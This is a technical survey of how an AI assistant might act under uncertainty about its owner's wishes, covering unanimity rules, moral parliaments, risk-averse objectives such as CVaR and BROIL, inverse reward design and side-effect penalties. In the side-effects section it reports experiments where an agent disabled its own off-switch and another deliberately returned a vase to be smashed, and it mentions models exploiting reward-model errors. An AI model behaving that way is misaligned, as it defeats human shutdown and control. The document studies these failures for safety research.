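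A moral parliament needs a rule for how many delegates must agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this question for real voters in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962). In their model, a person chooses a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up, and weighs two factors. The first is the expected harm from decisions that other people make against the person's wishes, which falls as the required majority grows and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The second is the time and effort needed to reach a decision, which rises with the required majority, steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

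The second cost climbs so steeply because of holdouts. When everyone must agree, each voter's consent is essential, so each can demand most of the benefit in return for it. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that even a slightly looser rule weakens this tactic, because the others can replace a stubborn member. In some American towns, neighbors could block an exception to the zoning rules only if the owners of more than a fifth of the nearby properties objected. Getting 80% of the owners to agree is much easier than getting all of them to agree.

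A four-fifths rule would let the assistant delete the files, since 90 of its 100 delegates are in favour. But Buchanan and Tullock also argue that a person will want near-unanimity for decisions that could do severe damage, such as taking away property rights. An assistant could likewise require near-unanimity to delete files and a simple majority to rename them.

The case for unanimity may be stronger for an assistant than for a legislature. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock write that a rational person should always support unanimity if reaching decisions costs almost nothing. Imaginary delegates don't have to haggle for weeks, and a designer can forbid them to bluff. But Buchanan and Tullock also count the lost benefits of failed agreements as a cost of decision-making, and faster computers don't remove that cost. If one delegate in 100 can stop the assistant from archiving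 anything, the disk stays full no matter how quickly the delegates deliberate. And because the files have only one owner, outvoting a delegate harms that owner if the delegate's hypothesis is true.

### Implementations

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman made an early attempt to implement voting between moral theories in code, using agents that faced trolley problems. Newer work uses language models to simulate bargaining between the theories instead.

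Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, address disagreement among several people. They define the ideal decision as the one those people would agree to under ideal conditions, and suggest measuring it by the product of everyone's gains. Because working this out takes a lot of effort, they want an AI system to use easier substitutes when little is at stake. For example, a town's ban on noise after 10 p.m. approximates what the neighbours would agree to. But enforcing the ban would benefit nobody if all the neighbours had accepted an invitation to a loud New Year's Eve party.

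They tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, following the usual rule led to the same answer as bargaining. In the other half, everyone involved would benefit if the agent broke the rule. An agent might have to decide, for instance, whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when nobody can reach the collaborator who owns it. Each model worked with four prompts:

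- The minimal prompt asked only for a judgment.
- The rule-based prompt asked the model to find the relevant rules and apply them.
- The bargaining prompt asked it to simulate a negotiation among the people affected.
- The last prompt asked it to choose between rules and bargaining, depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

Rule-based reasoning was short and nearly always right in the easy cases but did poorly in the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost perfect in both and used the most text. Letting the model choose balanced accuracy against length, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

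The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the test favored a prompt that asked for bargaining. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and counted the result of an ideal bargain as the correct answer. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not that the real collaborator would have agreed to let the agent open the file. Under the unanimity rule, the agent would have to leave the file closed if the collaborator would mind under even one plausible hypothesis.

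Their formula for choosing a method also brings back the need for a common unit, because it subtracts a penalty for the resources the method uses from the expected product of the gains. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes the product ten times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the system may choose slow bargaining where it would otherwise have followed a rule.

Szabo and Modgil change how many seats each moral theory gets, instead of how the delegates negotiate. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has too little time to predict. They therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of only 0.1 for evaluating the insulin option, while applying a duty to rescue people in immediate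 danger requires no such forecast. In a parliament, the utilitarian delegates would lose most of their seats for that option. The proposal is formal and includes a worked example, but nobody has yet shown that a robot could judge its own reliability well enough to use it.

### The agenda and the delegates

The parliament's decisions can depend on which questions it considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and who must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between two theories, with these values:

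| Jenny's choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, she reaches a Nash bargain in which she lets the two die and funds work on preventing extinction, an outcome worth 9 under both theories. If she considers them separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. She could avoid this problem by considering all her future decisions together, but no one can do that.

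Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agenda doesn't have to be arbitrary. It should contain the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should. This answer is less reassuring for software, because a system that can plan thousands of steps ahead would need a parliament with an enormous agenda.

Another problem is that voting on two options at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose one third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. They add that it is almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism, because Nick Beckstead has shown that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities, excessively timid, or inconsistent in this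 way.

The result can also depend on how the delegates divide into groups. If someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten varieties, and 10% in egoism, a rule that follows the single most probable theory chooses egoism. Newberry and Ord reply that delegates vote as individuals, so ten groups of nine utilitarians have as many votes as one group of 90. This works if all ten groups want the same thing. But suppose eight hypotheses have 11 delegates each, and each group wants to archive the files in a different folder, while a ninth hypothesis has 12 delegates who want to delete them. The 88 delegates who want to archive the files all strongly oppose deletion, but they believe it has a 12% chance of winning however they divide their votes, so they have little reason to agree on a folder. Deletion then wins with 12 votes to each folder's 11. Approval voting, in which each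 delegate can support several options, would solve this.

### What if the delegates can't agree?

Nash bargaining saved the old files only because leaving them alone was the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling choice of disagreement point, and list several candidates. One is the worst value that each theory assigns to any available option. Another is a lottery in which each theory's favourite option is chosen with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. These disagreement points lead to very different outcomes for the old files.

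| Disagreement point | Its value under hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 | Result of the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the files alone | 0, 0, 0 | Archive for certain |
| Worst value on the whole menu | 0, 0, −40 | Delete with probability 0.84 |
| Worst value, ignoring options that are worse than another under every hypothesis | 4, 3, −40 | Delete with probability 0.9 |
| Lottery between favourites | 9.4, 7.5, −35.8 | Delete with probability 0.9 |

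If the bargain uses the worst value on the whole menu as the baseline, adding a useless option can change the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah can fund cash transfers, a vegan campaign or a project against an infectious disease, and he is unsure whether animals count. If he gives both views equal credence, the bargain funds the disease project. Adding the option of injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine switches the bargain to cash transfers. This option is far worse for animals than the vegan campaign and no better for humans. Ignoring options of this kind removes the problem, but it also makes deletion of the old files slightly more likely.

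Kaczmarek and colleagues model the disagreement point on a market. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability, and if there is no deal, its representative spends that share as the theory recommends. When the resources can't be divided, the representatives get lottery tickets. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and two theories disagree about which shaft to block. A coin toss between the shafts is worth 15 under one theory and 7.5 under the other. Blocking neither shaft saves some of each species and is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to do that.

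For the old files, no such deal exists, and the lottery deletes them nine times out of ten. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version without randomness, which takes the action most likely to win the lottery and so deletes the files every time. A market is a reasonable model for dividing a charitable budget, because every theory can have a share of the money. It fits the old files less well, because only one hypothesis about the owner is true, and a 90% chance of being true doesn't justify giving a hypothesis 90% of the say over files that may be irreplaceable.

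## The case for adjustable caution between the average and the worst case

Expected value and maximin give different answers about the old files, because deletion has both the highest average, 4.4, and the lowest worst case, −40. A designer who finds one rule too risky and the other too cautious could choose something in between, and choose differently for different jobs. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The right reward function is unknown in both cases. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could be catastrophic, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would matter much less.

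### Averaging over the worst cases

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of a policy is its average value over the worst X% of cases. Here the cases are preference hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For deletion, the worst 10% consists of hypothesis 3 alone, so the CVaR is −40. The worst 20% also includes ten percentage points of hypothesis 2's probability, so the CVaR is the average of −40 and 8, which is −16. When X is 100, CVaR is the ordinary average, and when X is very small, it is the worst value.

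For a share $k$, a formula that works for any list of hypotheses is

$$\text{CVaR}_k(p) = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i P_i \max\big(0,\; \sigma - V_i(p)\big)\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ is a trial cut-off between the tail and the rest. For deletion with $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 8$, only hypothesis 3 falls below the cut-off, by 48, and the formula gives $8 - (0.1 \times 48)/0.1 = -40$. Raising the cut-off to 10 gives −46, so −40 is the maximum.

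*Value at risk*, a better-known measure in finance, is the value at the edge of the tail instead of the average inside it. For deletion, with the worst tenth as the tail, it is 8, since the owner gets at least 8 with 90% probability. It would still be 8 even if the loss under hypothesis 3 were a million. Brown and colleagues reject value at risk partly for this reason, and partly because finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard.

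### Mixing the average with the tail

Their method, known as BROIL, samples reward functions from the posterior and then chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{p}\;\; \lambda \sum_i P_i V_i(p) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_k(p)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the expected-value rule, and at $\lambda = 0$ it depends only on the tail. For the old files with $k = 0.1$, deletion scores $4.4\lambda - 40(1-\lambda)$ and archiving scores $3.5\lambda + 2(1-\lambda)$. Deletion scores higher only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.979. The arithmetic for the files is the author's own.

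The threshold is so high because hypothesis 3 counts twice, once in the average and once as the entire tail. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the assistant acts like an expected-value maximiser that gives hypothesis 3 a probability of 55%. At $\lambda = 0.979$, the equivalent probability is 11.9%, which is where the expected-value rule switches from deleting to archiving.

BROIL is a linear program, like the unanimity rule with known dynamics. The program adds the cut-off $\sigma$ and one extra variable $z_i$ for each hypothesis, which stands for the shortfall below the cut-off:

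$$\max_{\mu,\,\sigma,\,z}\; \lambda\sum_i P_i V_i(\mu) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i P_i z_i\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sigma - V_i(\mu),\;\; z_i \ge 0$$

As before, $\mu$ ranges over the state-action frequencies that the dynamics make possible. Once they had the sampled reward functions, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

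Their first experiment concerned a factory machine with four stages of wear. At each stage the agent could replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which has a low average cost but carries a small risk of a very high cost. That risk grows as the machine ages. The agent had 2,000 sampled reward functions and looked at the worst 1% of them. At $\lambda = 1$ it never replaced anything. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the second and third. Values in between lowered the expected return slightly and greatly improved results in the tail.

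In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells after watching one demonstration that stayed on white. The experiment again used 2,000 samples, this time with the worst 5% as the tail. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent cut through the red cells, and at $\lambda = 0$ it still crossed one of them. In some samples, white cells also carried a penalty, only slightly smaller than the penalty for red cells, so a long detour on white was itself a risk. When Brown and colleagues instead scored each policy by its margin over the demonstrator, the agent at $\lambda = 0$ avoided red completely. An agent's behavior under a cautious setting therefore also depends on what counts as a bad result.

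Both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed an older worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. That result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison scored policies by their returns under the sampled reward functions, the same returns BROIL optimises, and not under a separate true reward.

Brown and colleagues don't recommend setting $\lambda$ to 0 in general. They warn that even where the risks are high, an agent that attends only to improbable disasters can behave absurdly, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They cite a 2018 news story about a Waymo car that had trouble merging. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

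### From grids to simulated robots

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method that improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score every run under every sampled reward function, and average the scores to estimate each $V_i$.
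3. Find the cut-off $\sigma$ that maximises the CVaR formula.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its value, giving hypothesis $i$ the weight $\lambda P_i$, plus $(1-\lambda)P_i/k$ if its value is at or below the cut-off.

The extra scoring takes computation but no extra runs, which are usually the expensive part.

In one test, a simulated robot could take a shortcut through a grey region. Crossing it had a 70% chance of a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of no effect, a 5% chance of a loss of 40 and a 5% chance of a loss of 500, for an average gain of 5. At high $\lambda$ the robot went straight through, at 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low settings it avoided it almost entirely. But training became unstable near zero, and the policy for $\lambda = 0$ had both a lower average and a worse tail than the policy for $\lambda = 0.2$.

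The method did best when people's feedback was ambiguous. In one test, a robot had to use three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations to learn that collecting rubbish is good and entering a grey border is bad. Over ten training runs, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border. An agent that maximised the average reward function, learned from the same comparisons, collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. In the Atari game Boxing, the method scored 23.9 and maximising the average reward function scored 1.6. Javed and colleagues explain that the average reward function in Boxing favoured landing punches and did not account for the risk of being hit.

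These gains are large, but the tasks are small by current standards, and the Boxing result comes from three runs. Javed and colleagues also reported the best $\lambda$ for each of these two tasks, 0.8 and 0.3, whereas a real user would have to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the results. In a third task with demonstrations, which involved a robot arm, they used 0.15.

### What has followed

Later work has mostly changed the measure of the tail or applied the idea to language models. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, returned to value at risk because it is easier to estimate than CVaR when samples are few and tails are heavy. Their method also guards against errors in the estimated probabilities. It beat BROIL on the average and on value at risk at the 5%, 10% and 15% levels, although BROIL was not designed to maximise value at risk.

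*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses the same kind of weighted objective to train language models. It replaces the average with the score from one main reward model, and CVaR with the worst score from a set of plausible reward models. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) replaces reward functions with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It optimises for the worst case within a certain distance of the estimated probabilities, so this distance, rather than $\lambda$, sets the level of caution.

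Until recently, changing the level of caution meant training another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single language model that lets users set the tail share when using it. On a test of harmful answers, its average score over the worst fifth was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that share. An untrained model given the desired level of caution in its prompt scored 0.98. The main experiments used a very small model, with 70 million parameters. The tail consists of the model's own worst answers, as measured by one scoring model, so the method guards against unlucky samples but not against a mistaken account of what people want.

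### An exponential formula

A second way to move between the average and the worst case comes from work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from people's judgements guides the training of a language model. The language model may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores and then reducing it to one cautious number. If hypothesis $i$ gives an action the reward $r_i$, that number is

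$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \sum_i P_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

(This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one that measured how reliably a person chooses.) Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier applied the same kind of formula to uncertainty about how the environment works. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who may change the probabilities to make the action look bad, but pays for doing so:

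1. The adversary picks new probabilities $Q_i$ to minimise $\sum_i Q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i Q_i \ln(Q_i/P_i)$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as they move apart.
2. Setting the derivative to zero, with the $Q_i$ required to add up to 1, gives $Q_i = P_i e^{-r_i/\beta}/C$, where $C = \sum_i P_i e^{-r_i/\beta}$. The adversary shifts probability towards the hypotheses with low rewards.
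3. It follows that $\ln(Q_i/P_i) = -r_i/\beta - \ln C$. Substituting this into step 1 cancels the rewards and leaves $-\beta \ln C$, which is the formula.

If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for any change is too high, so the adversary leaves the probabilities alone and the result is the mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty is negligible and the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest reward. Taking the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ out of the logarithm gives $r_{\min} - \beta \ln \sum_i P_i e^{-(r_i - r_{\min})/\beta}$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the logarithm approaches a constant, so the second term vanishes.

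If the rewards follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes exactly $m - s^2/(2\beta)$. The formula therefore covers all three methods for combining reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The mean and the minimum are the two ends of its scale, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance is the Gaussian case.

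For the old files, the formula gives these values:

| $\beta$ | Archive | Delete | Delete, by the Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | −37.7 | −105.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | −17.6 | −6.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Archiving ranks first until $\beta$ reaches about 134. When we evaluate deletion, the adversary raises the probability of hypothesis 3 from 10% to about 94% at $\beta = 10$, but only to about 15% at $\beta = 100$.

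The Gaussian version works badly in the files example because the values are so lopsided. At $\beta = 1$ it gives deletion a value far below −40, lower than any hypothesis does, and at $\beta = 10$ it is not nearly pessimistic enough. Hahami and colleagues point out the first error but still recommend the Gaussian version as a default for small collections of reward models, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

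Their paper has no experiments, and its mathematics doesn't show that caution is right. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, $\beta \ln \sum_i P_i e^{r_i/\beta}$, in which uncertainty raises the score. The choice between the two depends on whether one fears that training will exploit errors in the reward model. That fear is reasonable in RLHF, but the formula doesn't justify it.

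### What the dial can and cannot do

The best argument for adjustable caution is that it can give an improbable objection more weight than its probability without letting it decide everything. Suppose the plausible set includes the fourth hypothesis from earlier, which has a probability of 1% and says that the person wants nothing moved, so archiving has a value of −1. The unanimity rule then forbids archiving. Under BROIL, with the worst tenth as the tail and $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, archiving still scores 1.7, leaving the files alone scores 0, and deletion scores −40, so the assistant archives the files. Dividing hypothesis 3 into ten less probable ones doesn't change these scores, because CVaR adds up their probabilities. Kira would also get her dinner, because every option gets a score.

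CVaR is the better choice for anyone worried about fanaticism, because improbable hypotheses sway the exponential formula more easily. CVaR over the worst tenth can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most ten, but the adversary in the exponential formula has no such limit. At $\beta = 200$, the assistant would normally delete the files, but a one-in-a-million hypothesis on which deletion loses about 1,470 is enough to stop it. Under the expected-value rule, the loss would have to be about 900,000.

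Both methods require someone to choose a parameter value, and it is hard to know in advance what a given value will mean in practice. The critical $\lambda$ for the files is 0.979, but if the assistant can also compress them, as in the earlier comparison with maximin, it never chooses deletion, and its choice between archiving and compressing depends on whether $\lambda$ exceeds 0.196. The parameter $\beta$ is even harder to interpret because it is measured in units of reward. Multiplying all the values in the table by ten leaves the critical $\lambda$ unchanged but raises the critical $\beta$ to about 1,340. Liu and colleagues doubt that any one risk level suits all users and applications. Letting the owner choose is sensible, but how much risk the owner would accept is itself a preference, and the assistant may be as unsure about it as about the files.

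Both methods also need a common unit across hypotheses, as the expected-value rule does. In the grid experiment, Brown and colleagues got one by scaling the weights of every sampled reward function to the same overall size. Like variance voting, this scaling discards any real difference in stakes between hypotheses.

A more serious worry is that the probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives hypothesis 3 a probability of 1% when it should be 10%, and hypothesis 1 is still twice as likely as hypothesis 2. The worst tenth now consists mostly of hypothesis 2, so deletion has a CVaR of 3.2 and archiving 2.9, and the assistant deletes the files even at $\lambda = 0$. Ruan and colleagues partly address this problem by assuming the worst probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimate. For the value-at-risk version, they prove that this is equivalent to keeping the estimate and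 using a stricter risk level. A designer who distrusts the posterior can therefore choose a more cautious setting, but has to judge how far off the posterior might be.

Finally, gains under one hypothesis can still outweigh a grave loss under another. If deletion were worth 1,000 under hypothesis 1 instead of 10, BROIL would delete the files at any $\lambda$ above about 0.066, even though the loss under hypothesis 3 would be just as large. The unanimity rule would still forbid the deletion. This kind of trade-off is harmless for a vacuum cleaner, but it is hard to defend when the loss is irreversible and the owner never agreed to the risk.

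A designer could avoid much of this by using CVaR in the constraint instead of the objective. The assistant would then take an action only if the action's margin over the threshold, averaged over the worst share $k$ of the hypotheses, is at least zero. This rule is the same as the unanimity rule if $k$ is no larger than the probability of the least likely hypothesis in the plausible set. With $k = 0.1$ and thresholds of 0, archiving is allowed even though it falls below the threshold under the fourth hypothesis, while deletion stays forbidden until $k$ reaches 0.56.

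## What acceptability is measured against

The thresholds of 0 in the file example represent the value of leaving the files alone. A designer could measure acceptability against something else, which would change the actions the assistant permits. The choice depends partly on which comparisons between hypotheses make sense, and the rules described so far require different comparisons.

### Shifting and rescaling one hypothesis

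Adding 50 to all of hypothesis 3's values, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the preferences it describes the same but can change what the assistant does.

| Rule | Original values | Hypothesis 3 plus 50 | Hypothesis 3 times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value chooses | delete | delete | archive |
| Maximin chooses | archive | delete | archive |
| A fixed threshold of 0 permits | leave alone, archive | all three | leave alone, archive |
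| A threshold at the default's value permits | leave alone, archive | leave alone, archive | leave alone, archive |

As before, the shift doesn't affect the expected-value choice. But maximin switches to deletion, which is now worth 10 under hypothesis 3, so its worst value is 8, compared with 3 for archiving. Deletion also clears a fixed threshold of 0, but not one set at the default's value, because leaving the files alone is now worth 50 under hypothesis 3.

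A shift can also let one hypothesis alone determine the maximin choice. If we subtract 50 from hypothesis 1's values instead, every action scores at least as low under hypothesis 1 as under any other, and the maximin choice is to delete the files. Puppe and Schlag (2006) say a central objection to maximin is that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for choosing without probabilities by asking which conditions each satisfies. One condition, which Maskin (1979) restates in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, is that adding a constant to every option's value in one state should not change the choice. Together with a few consistency conditions and the requirement that the states' labels don't matter, this condition singles out the rule of averaging an option's values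 across states with equal weights. The conditions that single out maximin replace this condition with the condition that listing the same state twice should make no difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people's welfare, which carry over to hypotheses:

- A *level comparison* is about whether one option under one hypothesis is at least as good as some option under another. Maximin needs these.
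- A *unit comparison* is about how large a gain under one hypothesis is relative to a gain under another. Expected value needs these, but each hypothesis can have its own zero.
- A *zero comparison* is about whether an option is above or below zero. A fixed threshold of 0 needs these, but each hypothesis can have its own unit.

When the threshold is the default action's value, the unanimity rule needs none of the three, because it never compares values across hypotheses. The hypotheses only have to share a default action.

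If no comparison between hypotheses is meaningful, a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. It shows that a single hypothesis must overrule all the rest under any method that ranks three or more options for any set of hypotheses, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options without regard to the others. The unanimity rule avoids this result because it doesn't rank all the options and because it treats one of them, the default, differently from the others.

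### Inverse Reward Design

The clearest worked case is *Inverse Reward Design*, the 2017 paper about the robot and the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, and not as its definition. The inference goes as follows:

1. The reward for a path $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The features $\phi(\xi)$ record, for example, how many steps the path spends on each kind of terrain, and the weights $w$ record how good or bad each kind is.
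2. The designer writes down weights $\tilde w$ with a training world in mind. She is more likely to choose weights that make the robot behave well in that world by her true standards.
3. Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\, dv$$

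Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features that the robot collects in the training world when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\phi_v$ is the same average for other weights $v$ that the designer could have written. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. The stated reward is no evidence about lava because the lava feature is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_v$, so the fraction always multiplies the true weight on lava by zero.

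Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a finite sample of those reward functions or by treating the designer as if she had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that her stated reward produces in the training world.

They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The robot drew a sample of weights from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst case over the sample. The experiment measured how often a robot entered lava in four settings:

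- In the first, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava.
- In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- In the third, it had only 50 raw measurements per cell, from which the designer had fitted a reward for dirt, grass and the target.
- In the fourth, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, so every lava cell got a wrong label.

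A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it in the first two settings and did about as well with the raw measurements. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots because some lava cells looked like the target before planning began. The experiment used small grids and a simulated designer, but it shows that a robot can avoid a danger that nobody mentioned.

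The robot also avoids good things that nobody mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because the posterior is equally uninformative about both and a worst-case planner responds only to the bad possibilities. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this.

### Zero points and reference paths

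The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* gives an argument directly relevant to the unanimity rule. Suppose the robot can take action 1 or action 2, and someone shifts the features so that action 2's are all zero. Action 2 is then worth 0 under every sampled reward function, so its worst value is 0. Action 1 has a higher worst value only if it is worth more than 0 under every sample, so the robot stays with action 2 unless action 1 is better under all of them.

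Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this as a defect, because the zero points of features usually depend on arbitrary encoding choices, which should not decide what a robot does. They conclude that a reward always needs a reference point. The unanimity rule uses the same effect deliberately, with a reference option that there is good reason to single out. If there is no such option, the rule's caution is arbitrary too.

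They tried three reference points in a preliminary test:

- **The starting state.** This is the version described earlier, in which an uninformed robot tends to stay put.
- **The features collected in training.** The robot tends to look for a path resembling those it would have followed in the training world.
- **All possible paths.** For each reward function $w_i$, the robot subtracts $\log \int \exp(w_i^\top \phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available under $w_i$.

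The features collected in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps still usually allowed a path like those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

A larger difference came from how the robot took the worst case. It could find the worst reward function for a whole path or find a new one at every step:

$$\max_\xi \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{t} \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

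Taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole path, probably because the sample was small. Suppose that lava and ice are each bad in one sampled reward function out of ten, independently. The step-by-step version protects against both if at least one sample makes lava bad and at least one makes ice bad, and the chance of this with 20 samples is 77%. The whole-path version gives full protection only if a single sample makes both bad, and the chance that any of the 20 does is 18%.

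The step-by-step version also forbids more than the unanimity rule. Suppose moving one folder gains 5 under one hypothesis and loses 3 under another, and moving a second folder does the reverse. Moving both gains 2 under each hypothesis, but adding up the worst case for each step gives a loss of 6. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists three possible ways to plan: using the worst case per state, using the worst case per path, and comparing with baseline features.

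### Doing nothing

The most developed work on doing nothing as a baseline concerns *side effects*, the damage an agent does while pursuing a badly specified goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent gets a reward for its task but pays a penalty if an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

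$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest expected return the agent could get under auxiliary reward function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent receives a large penalty for breaking a machine because many goals require a working one.

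The auxiliary reward functions don't have to be plausible hypotheses about what people want. Turner and colleagues needed only five randomly generated ones to prevent side effects in a test where an agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used much larger simulated worlds and needed only one. Preserving the ability to pursue almost any goal seems to preserve the ability to pursue the right one, at least in these worlds.

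"Doing nothing" has several meanings, and *Conservative Agency* compared three of them. All three versions of AUP left the crate retrievable and avoided bumping into a person. They differed on the other tests:

| Compared with | Leaves its off-switch working | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | no | yes | no |
| Never having acted | yes | no | yes |
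| Not acting at this step | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalized for any change, so it blocked the pallet. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. The penalty also has to count gains in ability, not just losses. Avoiding shutdown increases an agent's ability to pursue its goals, and an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch.

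The step-by-step baseline passed every test, but it describes what happens by default, which may not be what should happen. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of a car that has accelerated and will keep moving if it does nothing. Hitting a pedestrian at a red light is then part of the baseline, so the car has no incentive to brake.

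The unanimity rule has a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the assistant has mistakenly started a job that will delete the old files in an hour. If the default is to do nothing from now on, it is worth 10, 8 and −40 under hypotheses 1, 2 and 3. Cancelling the job is worth 0 under every hypothesis, which is below the threshold under hypotheses 1 and 2, so the rule forbids it. Measuring from before the job started solves this case, because cancelling is then worth the same as the default, and deletion is worth less than the default under hypothesis 3.

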